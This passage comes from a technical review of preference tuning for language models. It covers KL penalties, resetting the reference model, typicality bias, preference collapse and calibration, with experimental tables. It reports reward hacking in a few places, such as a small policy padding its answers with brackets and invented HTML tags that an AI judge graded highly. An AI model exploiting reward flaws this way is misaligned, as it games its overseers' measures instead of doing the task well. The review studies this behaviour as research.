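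A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't stop the optimal response from almost disappearing during training. For the policy to get within ε of the best reward, the penalty's coefficient β must be no larger than roughly ε, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only once the optimal response has almost disappeared. The penalized objective still has a good optimum, since the reward-tilted distribution makes optimal responses at least as likely as the reference does, but training takes extremely long to reach it.

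### Why strong penalties with resets reach the optimum

With resets, β can stay large, because each round only has to improve a little on the last. Optimization theorists call this procedure mirror descent. If every round reaches its optimum, the K-reset formula gives the policy after K rounds, and a short argument shows how good that policy is.

The policy after K rounds is the best possible policy for a single round at β/K. It must therefore score at least as well on that objective as the base model restricted to optimal responses. This restricted model has the maximum reward, and its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of an optimal response. The K-round policy's own penalty can't be negative, so its reward falls short of the maximum by at most

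(β/K) × log(1/p).

With p = 1/6 and β = 1, the shortfall is below 0.01 after 180 rounds. A single round at β = 1/180 has the same optimum, but resetting the reference splits that hard problem into 180 easier ones.

Real training only approximates each optimum, and the errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that the final policy keeps almost the same guarantee if every round ends close enough to its target. On most prompts, all the intermediate policies also remain at least half as likely as the base model to give an optimal response. But the condition is strict. In the example with p = 1/6, their formula requires about 250 rounds, each ending within a KL divergence of about six billionths of its target. The condition is sufficient, and training may well succeed without meeting it.

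A further bound, on the number of training steps, assumes a simplified policy that adjusts one set of weights over fixed features of the prompt and response, and a reward that is a linear function of the same features. Under these assumptions, a version of the PPO algorithm with resets needs a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, with no exponential term.

All of these results take a bounded reward function as given. Each sampled response comes with its score, and an optimal response is one that the function scores highest. The proofs don't depend on whether people would agree with the scores. This matters little when the reward comes from checking a mathematical answer, but with a fitted reward model, r + e replaces r, and the theorems guarantee efficient progress towards the responses that the model scores highest, including any that it overrates.

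### A fixed reward model

Suppose people slightly prefer response A to response B, but a reward model fitted to their judgements scores B higher by 0.1. If the initial reference produces both equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy favors B by 2.7 to 1 after one round, and by 148 to 1 after five rounds if the reference is reset to the latest policy each time. Drawing thousands of new responses each round makes the estimate of the policy's average score more precise but adds no information about whether people prefer B. In Huang and colleagues' terms, coverage of the top-scoring response, B, keeps improving, even though people prefer A and the policy produces it less and less often.

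New responses can also make matters worse by moving the policy toward kinds of text on which the reward model had little or no training data. Ackermann and colleagues compared an exact reward with a fallible one, without resets, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fallible reward came from a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5.

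| Model size and reward | Before training | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, exact check | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 0.5 billion, model as judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion, exact check | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 1.5 billion, model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When an exact check scored the answers, the penalty for moving away from the reference lowered accuracy, though its strength hadn't been tuned. When a judge scored them, training improved the model with the penalty and ruined it without one. The smaller policy, trained without the penalty, learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge graded highly. Resetting the reference removes part of the protection that a fixed reference provides.

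Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless got better summaries by resetting the reference while keeping the reward model fixed, but their explanation covers only errors that show up as sharp peaks in the reward. They acknowledge that it doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. A consistent bias towards long answers could produce such a region, and looking for sharp peaks wouldn't reveal it.

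### Resets in reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have used resets at large scale. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds. At each step the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and rules checked the answers and their format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of the resets from the rest of the training.

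The run used β = 0.001, so with a reward gap of 1, the optimum of the first round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only a rough guide, because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of 16 answers. Further rounds can't sharpen that target meaningfully. The policy must have stopped far short of it each time, so the resets can only have changed the path the policy took during training.

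This matches the general idea of Huang and colleagues' theory better than its details. Their guarantee for PPO uses a β at least as large as the biggest reward, which is at least a thousand times DeepSeek's value. They also advise solving each round fairly accurately, but note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch of responses and often use no penalty.

The later model, DeepSeek-R1, also learned from preferences. Its developers fitted a reward model for helpfulness to 66,000 pairs that another DeepSeek model had judged. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. If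 the reference was still reset every 400 steps, the preference phase can have included only about one reset. The developers therefore reset freely when training against exact checks and trained only briefly on a fitted reward, which is consistent with the table at the start of this section.

ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning runs, resets the reference for a more practical reason. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, and Huang and colleagues report that ProRL found it can come to dominate the training loss and slow the policy's updates. Resetting the reference brings the penalty back to zero. Ackermann and colleagues add that ProRL resets when the reward has stopped improving, whereas they reset on a fixed schedule and kept training well past that point.

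For the Kimi models K1.5 and K2, the reset is part of the loss. In each iteration the current policy π_t writes a batch of responses, and training then adjusts the new policy π to reduce the average of

( β log[ π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] − [ r(x, y) − average reward ] )².

The reference is always the policy that generated the batch. Huang and colleagues point out that the loss is slightly biased, because it uses the average reward where the exact optimum requires β log Z. In the earlier example with three responses, the average reward is 0.70, while β log Z is 1.03 at β = 1 and 0.73 at β = 10. A large β therefore keeps the bias small. It also makes each step smaller, but the repeated resets make up for this.

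Few experiments isolate the effect of the reset. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), on teaching models to reason in other languages, reports a substantial drop in performance without its late reset, but that comparison also removes the KL penalty.

### Exploration and tempered references

A result from control theory shows how repeated resets affect a policy's randomness. In *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2026) study a controller for a system with unknown dynamics. The controller applies an input proportional to the system's state and adds random noise. The noise is necessary because several different systems would otherwise fit the data equally well.

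In this method, the controller repeatedly improves its policy under a KL penalty. If the reference is always the current policy and the penalty weight stays fixed, each improvement adds to the precision of the noise, which is the reciprocal of its variance. In the simplest version, precision starts at 1 and grows by 1 each time, so after 99 improvements it is 100 and the variance is 0.01, just as if one measurement had been counted a hundred times.

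Bhole and colleagues prevent the decline by tempering the reference. They raise the current policy's density to a power α below 1 and rescale it, which multiplies the precision by α before the next improvement adds to it. With α = 0.9 in the same example, the precision levels off at 10 and the variance levels off at 0.1.

When the system is known, the controller still approaches the best possible policy without tempering, only more slowly, so losing exploration does no lasting harm. When the system must be learned from data, exploration noise makes the data informative. Bhole and colleagues prove that, in this case, tempering keeps the noise above a minimum if the updates are small and the data are already informative enough. They leave open whether the remaining noise would itself guarantee informative data.

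The results for language models and for controllers are compatible. Resets preserve coverage of the responses that score highest under a given reward, but make all other responses rarer. If the reward is exact, little of value is lost. But if developers plan to collect new judgements later, the rarer responses may include the ones they most need people to compare.

Tempering would need a change to work on text. Raising a policy to the power 0.9 in each of 40 rounds leaves the original base model with an exponent of only about 0.015, so the policy would drift towards a uniform distribution over token strings, nearly all of which are gibberish. Multiplying the tempered policy by the base model to the power 0.1 in each round, then rescaling, would avoid this. The base model would keep an exponent of 1, and the total tilt would level off at the equivalent of ten rounds.

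### New judgements in each round

New human judgements on the current policy's responses address both weaknesses of a fixed reward model. Their sampling errors are largely independent of those in the earlier judgements, and they cover the kinds of text the policy now produces. Ackermann and colleagues mention this as an established but costly way to keep a reward accurate. New response pairs aren't enough without new judgements. Fu and Xue's later rounds used new responses, but the same reward model judged them all.

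Even with entirely new judgements, a reset adds the new reward to the old one when it should average the two. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) provide data that can test whether the rewards add. They ran DPO in two stages on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the model from the first stage as the reference for the second. Each stage trained for one epoch on a different objective, such as helpfulness and then harmlessness. They used four datasets and tried the objectives in both orders.

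They measured the margin on held-out pairs. The margin is β times the average amount by which training raised the winner's log-odds over the loser, always relative to the original model. If a reset simply adds rewards, the margin after both stages should equal the sum of the margins from training on each objective alone. This requires the second stage to make about the same change wherever it starts, but neither stage has to reach its optimum. The table compares that sum with the margins measured after both stages.

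| Held-out pairs | This objective alone | Other objective alone | Sum | Both, this one first | Both, this one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | 14.07 | 1.32 | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
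| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| UltraFeedback, instruction-following | 8.20 | 6.15 | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 5.33 | 7.47 | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

The sum comes within 15% of the measured margin in 12 of the 16 cases and within 28% in all of them. These are averages from single training runs, but the agreement is close for such a simple formula.

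Bhandari and colleagues studied when later training makes a model forget earlier preferences, and found effects ranging from partial loss to improvement. Adding the second stage's preferences to the first's accounts for much of this variation. On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness after helpfulness cut the helpfulness margin by 69%. But training for harmlessness alone also lowered that margin, to −0.51, so the second stage may have added a conflicting preference without erasing the first. They also found that the second stage's updates were nearly at right angles to the gradients of the earlier objective, with little sign that training was directly undoing what the model had learned.

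Adding rewards also lets a strong objective outweigh a weak one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margins are about twenty times the helpfulness margins. When training on harmlessness came second, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of helpfulness pairs on which the policy had moved towards the preferred response fell from 67% to 57%. The average rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others.

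A direct test of new feedback would need a second set of judgements on the *same* objective, which none of these experiments collected. UltraFeedback comes closest, because its two objectives overlap so much that training on either teaches most of the other. When training on honesty followed training on instruction-following, the margin on instruction-following nearly doubled, from 8.2 to 15.1, but the share of pairs on which the policy had moved towards the winner rose only from 85.1% to 87.8%.

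## When the feedback already contains the prior

Collecting new judgements in each round makes the sampling errors independent, but it doesn't change the tastes that raters share, such as a possible preference for familiar text. The reference model already favors familiar text because it learned to predict what people usually write. If raters also reward it, the update counts the same preference twice, once in the prior and once in the feedback. This differs from the double counting that occurs when a reference model has been fitted to preference pairs, where the prior already contains information from the feedback.

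### How the prior gets an exponent

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this taste typicality bias. They expect it from older findings in psychology, for example that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to find easily processed text more truthful. In their model, the reward behind raters' choices is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

where q is the true quality of the response and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. In the reward-tilted distribution, exp(r/β) then splits into exp(q/β) and π_ref raised to the power α/β. The second factor combines with the reference model that is already there, which gives

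π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( q(x, y)/β ).

If α = β, the exponent is 2, and the policy would be right if a second, independent source had exactly the same leanings as the reference model. Typicality bias of this size therefore counts the prior twice, whereas a reference reset counts the evidence twice.

The table adds the bias to the earlier example with three responses, at β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Quality | Tuned, α = 0 | Tuned, α = 0.5 | Tuned, α = 1 |
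|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The bias matters most when responses are equally good. Unbiased feedback would then leave the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for any β. With biased feedback, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 give an exponent of 6, which raises the first response's probability to 0.95.

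The formula can also be written as

π*(y|x) ∝ [ π_ref(y|x) · exp( q(x, y)/(α + β) ) ]^((α + β)/β).

The part in square brackets is what unbiased feedback would produce with a stronger penalty, α + β, and the outer exponent sharpens it. However small β is, a response that is less probable under the reference than another therefore needs a quality advantage of more than α per unit of difference in log probability to become the more probable one under the policy. With α = 0.5, a response that is ten times less probable under the reference needs an advantage of more than 1.15.

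More preference pairs don't remove the bias, because they only make the estimate of the biased reward more precise. New raters don't remove it either if they share the same taste. After K rounds, with the reference reset each round, the original reference has the exponent 1 + Kα/β, even if every round uses new judgements.

### Estimating α

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that used the difference in the responses' average log-probability per token under a base model to predict which response was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of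 about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above it raised the more typical response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a slightly smaller α, 0.46 to 0.49, from a fit to all 28,283 pairs that adjusts for differences in correctness. In a separate check on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because the check doesn't hold correctness fixed, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets.

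These results make it fairly clear that raters favor text to which base models assign high probability. It is less clear that this is a bias. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or coherence, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. In that case, the raters and the reference model favor the same answer because both track quality, which isn't double counting.

Predictability is hard to separate from quality. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to produce pairs of short stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Raising the sampling temperature made stories less predictable, but it also made some of them incoherent. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. Eight pairs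 are too few for a firm conclusion, but some of the α in HelpSteer could easily reflect differences in quality like these.

The units also don't match, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of T tokens, the average is the total divided by T, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(βT). The table shows how much this matters for α = 0.57.

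| Response length | Exponent at β = 0.1 | Exponent at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 571 |
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 29.5 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 3.9 |

At β = 0.1, typicality bias sharpens a 200-token answer about as much as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.97, which is hardly noticeable. The bias could still matter a great deal for one-word answers, or with the much smaller β that some reinforcement learning runs use. But HelpSteer's ratings don't show that the same α applies to one-word answers. The estimate is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the claim in *Verbalized Sampling* that typicality bias plays a central role in the loss of variety after tuning.

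### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A policy that has collapsed onto the most typical answer to each prompt gives the same joke whenever it is asked for one. They reason that it will still give a varied list when asked for a distribution, because a varied list is the most typical answer to that request.

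The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did. Much of this gain comes from asking for several answers at once. On jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 with an ordinary prompt, 58.8 with a request for a list and 62.5 with a request for a list with probabilities. In the same order, the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9 for poems, and 22.2, 29.6 and 34.7 for stories. Quality scores fell by one to three points out of 100.

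The prompt's success is weak evidence about whether raters caused the collapse, because the prompt should work whenever a model can describe more variety than it produces. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists typicality bias as one of several proposed causes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) proposes a more immediate cause. It finds that after instruction tuning, the next-token probabilities are too concentrated for a single call to act as a random draw.

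### Reward models built from the same base

Familiarity can also enter the reward without coming from raters. Developers typically build the reward model from the SFT model, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes. The reward model therefore starts with the same internal representations as the reference model, which is usually also the SFT model.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured what reward models keep from the language models they are built on. They used ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Google's Gemma, to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words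 about relationships, such as "love". The log-probabilities of the underlying language models differed in the same way, even before instruction tuning.

They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a larger dataset, most of the gap was gone after about 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, another open model family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

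The reward model's starting weights act like a Bayesian prior over rewards. More data can gradually outweigh this prior, though it can't remove a taste that raters share. If the policy comes from the same base model, whatever remains of the prior adds to the leanings already in the reference model. Christian and colleagues conclude that regularization addresses only half of the problem, because the reward model has inherited biases of its own.

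They didn't estimate α or tune policies with these reward models, and a difference between two model families on one-word answers isn't enough to determine how strongly a reward model favors text typical of its own base. A more direct test would fit a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model to the same pairs, tune a Llama policy with each, and compare how much the two policies amplify the tendencies of the Llama reference. DPO avoids part of the problem because its implicit reward starts at zero for every response, but the network can still generalize from the pairs in ways that reflect its pretraining.

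### Judgements from a related model

When an AI model makes the judgements, it may find similar text predictable to the reference model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge finds easy to predict, whether or not they had written it. The paper suggests that judges seem to prefer their own writing because it is more predictable to them.

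Later measurements show that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. If perplexity explained everything, the self-preference ratio would have been 1 in this group. It was 1.03 on a set of health questions but 1.48 on programming problems.

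How much a judge favors a student model depends a good deal on how closely the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured this bias using students fine-tuned on synthetic data.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% |
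| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The feedback already contains the prior when a pipeline fine-tunes the reference model on one model's responses and then uses that model, or a closely related one, to judge the preference pairs. The judge's preferences then shape both the prior and the evidence. A judge from an unrelated model family should reduce this overlap, but it may still share preferences that most language models learn from similar text.

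Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether tuning makes this worse. They followed two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model to final model. At each stage, the model wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Tuning made the stories 7% to 25% less surprising per token to a base model from the other family, but it barely changed the judging. When the models were asked which story was better, no tuned judge's preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. The study used only ten prompts, so the data can't exclude a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

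Multiplying their changes in choice probability by four puts them on roughly the same scale as α, because the logistic function has a slope of one quarter near even odds. For the OLMo-2 base model, this gives an α of about 0.23, less than half the estimate for HelpSteer's raters. For the Zephyr family, α is about −0.1 before tuning and −0.3 after DPO, which would mean these models prefer less predictable stories, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. So AI judges don't all reward predictable text, at least in fiction. Because no judge read stories from its own model family, the experiment doesn't show how a judge would treat responses from a closely related model.

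### Preference collapse with a perfect reward

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) object to the prior even when it enters only once (*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*). Suppose that 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and the reward model captures this exactly, as odds of 7 to 3. If the reference model favors apples by 4 to 1, tuning at β = 1 multiplies the two odds together, and the resulting policy chooses apples 90% of the time. If the reference model favors oranges by 99 to 1, the policy chooses apples only about 2% of the time, even though most people prefer them.

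In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the policy practically ignores a minority's preferences. Better preference data can't prevent this, since the reward in the example is already perfect. Replacing the KL divergence with another of the same general type doesn't prevent it either. A small β causes a similar collapse even with an even-handed reference.

Xiao and colleagues tested how often reference models are this lopsided by generating two responses to each of many prompts and comparing their probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's total probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. The researchers suspect this is mostly because the responses differ in length, since each added token lowers a response's probability.

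If so, the measurement overstates the danger to minority opinions. A reference model could recommend tea half the time, in a thousand equally likely wordings, and coffee the other half, always in the same words. Each wording of the tea recommendation would then be a thousand times less probable than the coffee recommendation. Testing whether tuning suppresses an opinion therefore requires adding up the probabilities of all the responses that express it.

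### A penalty that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues propose that the policy should instead match the reward model's preferences exactly:

π(y|x) = exp( r(x, y) ) / Σ exp( r(x, y′) ),

with the sum over all possible responses y′. This extends the Bradley-Terry model from two responses to many. In the example with three responses it gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whatever the reference probabilities are.

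They work out which penalty has this policy as its optimum. Let R(π) be an unknown term added to the reward of each response. At the maximum, as in the derivation of the reward-tilted distribution,

r + R(π) + π R′(π)

must be the same for every response. Matching requires r to equal log π plus a constant, and substituting this gives R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant. The left side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The objective is therefore the average reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are.

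As Xiao and colleagues note, this is the ordinary KL-penalized objective with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, which in Bayesian terms is a flat prior. But a flat prior over strings of tokens gives gibberish at least as much probability as English, and the reward model has never learned to score gibberish. When they trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. One response from Llama-2-7B was the word "thank" repeated over and over.

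The practical version of the method brings the reference model back as a filter. Where the reference probability is above a threshold, the entropy term applies and the exact probability no longer matters. Below the threshold, the ordinary KL penalty applies. The tested thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. At most ten whole responses to a prompt can have a probability of 0.1 or more, so the experiments presumably apply the rule to single tokens, although the proof is about whole responses.

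The measure of success was the KL divergence between the policy's preferences within pairs and the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the filtered version with a threshold of 0.3 reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57. It also increased the average response length from 108 to 254 tokens and made the outputs less varied, according to the paper's own measure of entropy. If most responses are of similar length, their probabilities are easier to compare, which could explain some of the improvement. The evaluation didn't include human judgments of the responses.

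Xiao and colleagues used separate parts of the dataset for SFT, reward modelling and tuning, so the reference model in these experiments hadn't learned from the reward model's data. Their objection is therefore to having an informative prior at all, not to counting data twice.

### What the prior is for

A Bayesian would reply that a posterior should differ from what the data alone suggest. If it always matched the raw proportions, the prior would have no purpose. In language tuning, the prior is mainly there to give sensible text higher probability than nonsense, and without it the perplexity was 2,344.

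Xiao and colleagues want the policy's answers to reflect the distribution of opinion, as a survey would. In one of their examples, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. In the Bayesian view described by Korbak and co-authors, the policy should instead produce responses that the reference model might plausibly write and that people would also accept. The share of people who prefer a response is then evidence of how good it is, not a target for how often the policy should write it.

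For most requests, the Bayesian aim seems better. If 90% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question, a policy that matched them would give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and require matching only for prompts that depend on personal opinion and have no single correct answer. On those prompts their objection is much stronger. A reference model may mention coffee more than tea only because more people write about coffee, which is poor evidence of what the restaurant's customers want to drink. The model's ability to write good sentences justifies a strong prior over wording but not over opinions, and the KL penalty can't constrain the wording without also constraining the opinions.

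Typicality bias complicates both positions. If raters reward familiarity with weight α, a policy that matches their preferences perfectly is proportional to π_ref^α · exp(q), so the reference model still influences the result even when it is removed from the objective. At α = 1, this is exactly the policy that the usual KL penalty would produce at β = 1 with unbiased raters. The raters' feedback would then already contain the whole prior, and adding the KL penalty would count it twice.

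## Overconfidence in tuned models and what has been measured

Counting either the feedback or the prior twice should make a tuned model overconfident in some sense. But researchers use "overconfidence" for at least four different quantities, and double counting is directly relevant to only two of them, how concentrated the policy is and what preferences it implies.

### Four measures

A policy may put most of its probability on a few responses. Researchers measure this concentration by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing their wording or meaning. The Vendi score, for example, estimates how many clearly different responses a sample contains. Such a score has no correct value. A model that always answers "56" when asked for 7 × 8 is concentrated but not overconfident.

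Answer probabilities do have a standard, which is accuracy. On a multiple-choice question, researchers take the model's probabilities for the option letters, rescale them to sum to one, and treat the highest as the model's confidence. They then sort the questions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |,

where n_b of the N questions fall into bin b. A model that is 80% confident on every question and right on 60% of them has an ECE of 0.20. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so one has to look at the bins to see whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

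Stated confidence is what a model writes about its own answer, such as "I am 90% sure". Researchers compare it with accuracy in the same way. It can differ from the answer probabilities because the model learned to write such phrases as text.

For responses A and B, a policy trained with DPO implies that people prefer A with probability σ(g), where g is A's implicit reward minus B's. This probability is about which response people prefer, not which is correct. If the model gives the responses it ranks higher a 94% probability on a set of new pairs, but labelers agree with it only 80% of the time, it is overconfident about people's preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes code that bins such probabilities for reward models, but its DPO code reports only how often the implicit reward is higher for the response labelers preferred. The same binning works for DPO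 as long as which response is called A doesn't depend on labelers' preferences. If A were always the preferred response, the observed preference for A would be 100% in every bin. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this by using the texts of the responses to set their order.

### What double counting predicts

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 labelers prefer A to B, and the original reference model writes both equally often. The table shows how different kinds of training affect two of the measures.

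| Training | Policy's probability of A | Implied preference for A, measured from the original reference |
|---|---|---|
| One run at β = 1 | 80% | 80% |
| One run at β = 0.5 | 94% | 80% |
| Two runs at β = 1, same labelers | 94% | 94% |
| Two runs at β = 1, new labelers in the second | 94% | 94% |

The implied preference can distinguish double counting from a smaller β, which concentration can't do, because the implicit reward includes the factor β, and this cancels the extra movement that a smaller β allows. But ordinary DPO code measures the reward from the latest reference model, so the second run implies 80% again. The overconfidence appears only in a comparison between the final policy and the model from before any of the feedback.

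As before, reusing the labelers changes only the sampling errors, so the last two rows are identical.

Predicting overconfidence in answer probabilities requires further assumptions, because labelers compare whole responses, not option letters. Suppose a model is 70% confident in one of two options and is right 70% of the time. If tuning squares its odds without teaching it anything about the question, its confidence rises to 84% while its accuracy stays at 70%. Tuning that counts preferences about tone twice need not have this effect. Predictions about stated confidence require even more assumptions, because it also depends on how labelers react to confident wording.

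### Variety lost at each stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on concentration. It compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, with 16 responses to each prompt. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table gives the change in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

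| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety happened during SFT, which trains on demonstrations rather than verdicts between responses, so it came before training had counted any preference. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger drop in the Think models to their SFT data, which came from only two teacher models. DPO then had little variety left to remove. The Instruct models started from the Think SFT model but trained on broader data. They recovered some variety, then lost more of it in DPO.

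*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a similar pattern in the older OLMo 2 with a different measure, which asks how surprising each response remains to a base model that has already read the others. The score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total drop. (One of the paper's tables gives a p-value of 1.0 for the DPO step, which conflicts with its text and with the size of the effect, and is probably a misprint.)

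Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs and found that some of the lost variety had consisted of mistakes. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, but on the programming problems in MBPP only 38% did. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a language model judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Whether the preferred stories make up for the lost variety depends on whether readers want one story or several.

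### Answer probabilities after tuning

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's answer probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the tuned model's did not. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in four open models, using questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Preference method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
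|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | DPO | 62% | 0.195 | 0.113 |
| Vicuna 7B | Reinforcement learning | 43% | 0.142 | 0.060 |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 62% | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 63% | 0.201 | 0.080 |

These figures don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers deliberately chose models with poor calibration. Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

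Temperature scaling raises all of a model's probabilities to the same power, fitted on separate questions, and rescales them so that they sum to one. If tuning had only sharpened well-calibrated probabilities by a common power, temperature scaling would remove all of the miscalibration. It removed between 42% and 60%, so uniform sharpening seems to explain roughly half of it.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues suggest that the cause is preference collapse, in which the policy favors the winner of a pair by more than the share of people who prefer it. But any β below 1 has this effect by design, so their explanation doesn't require double counting.

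In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data from seven tasks, separately with SFT, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. In the table, discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

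| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

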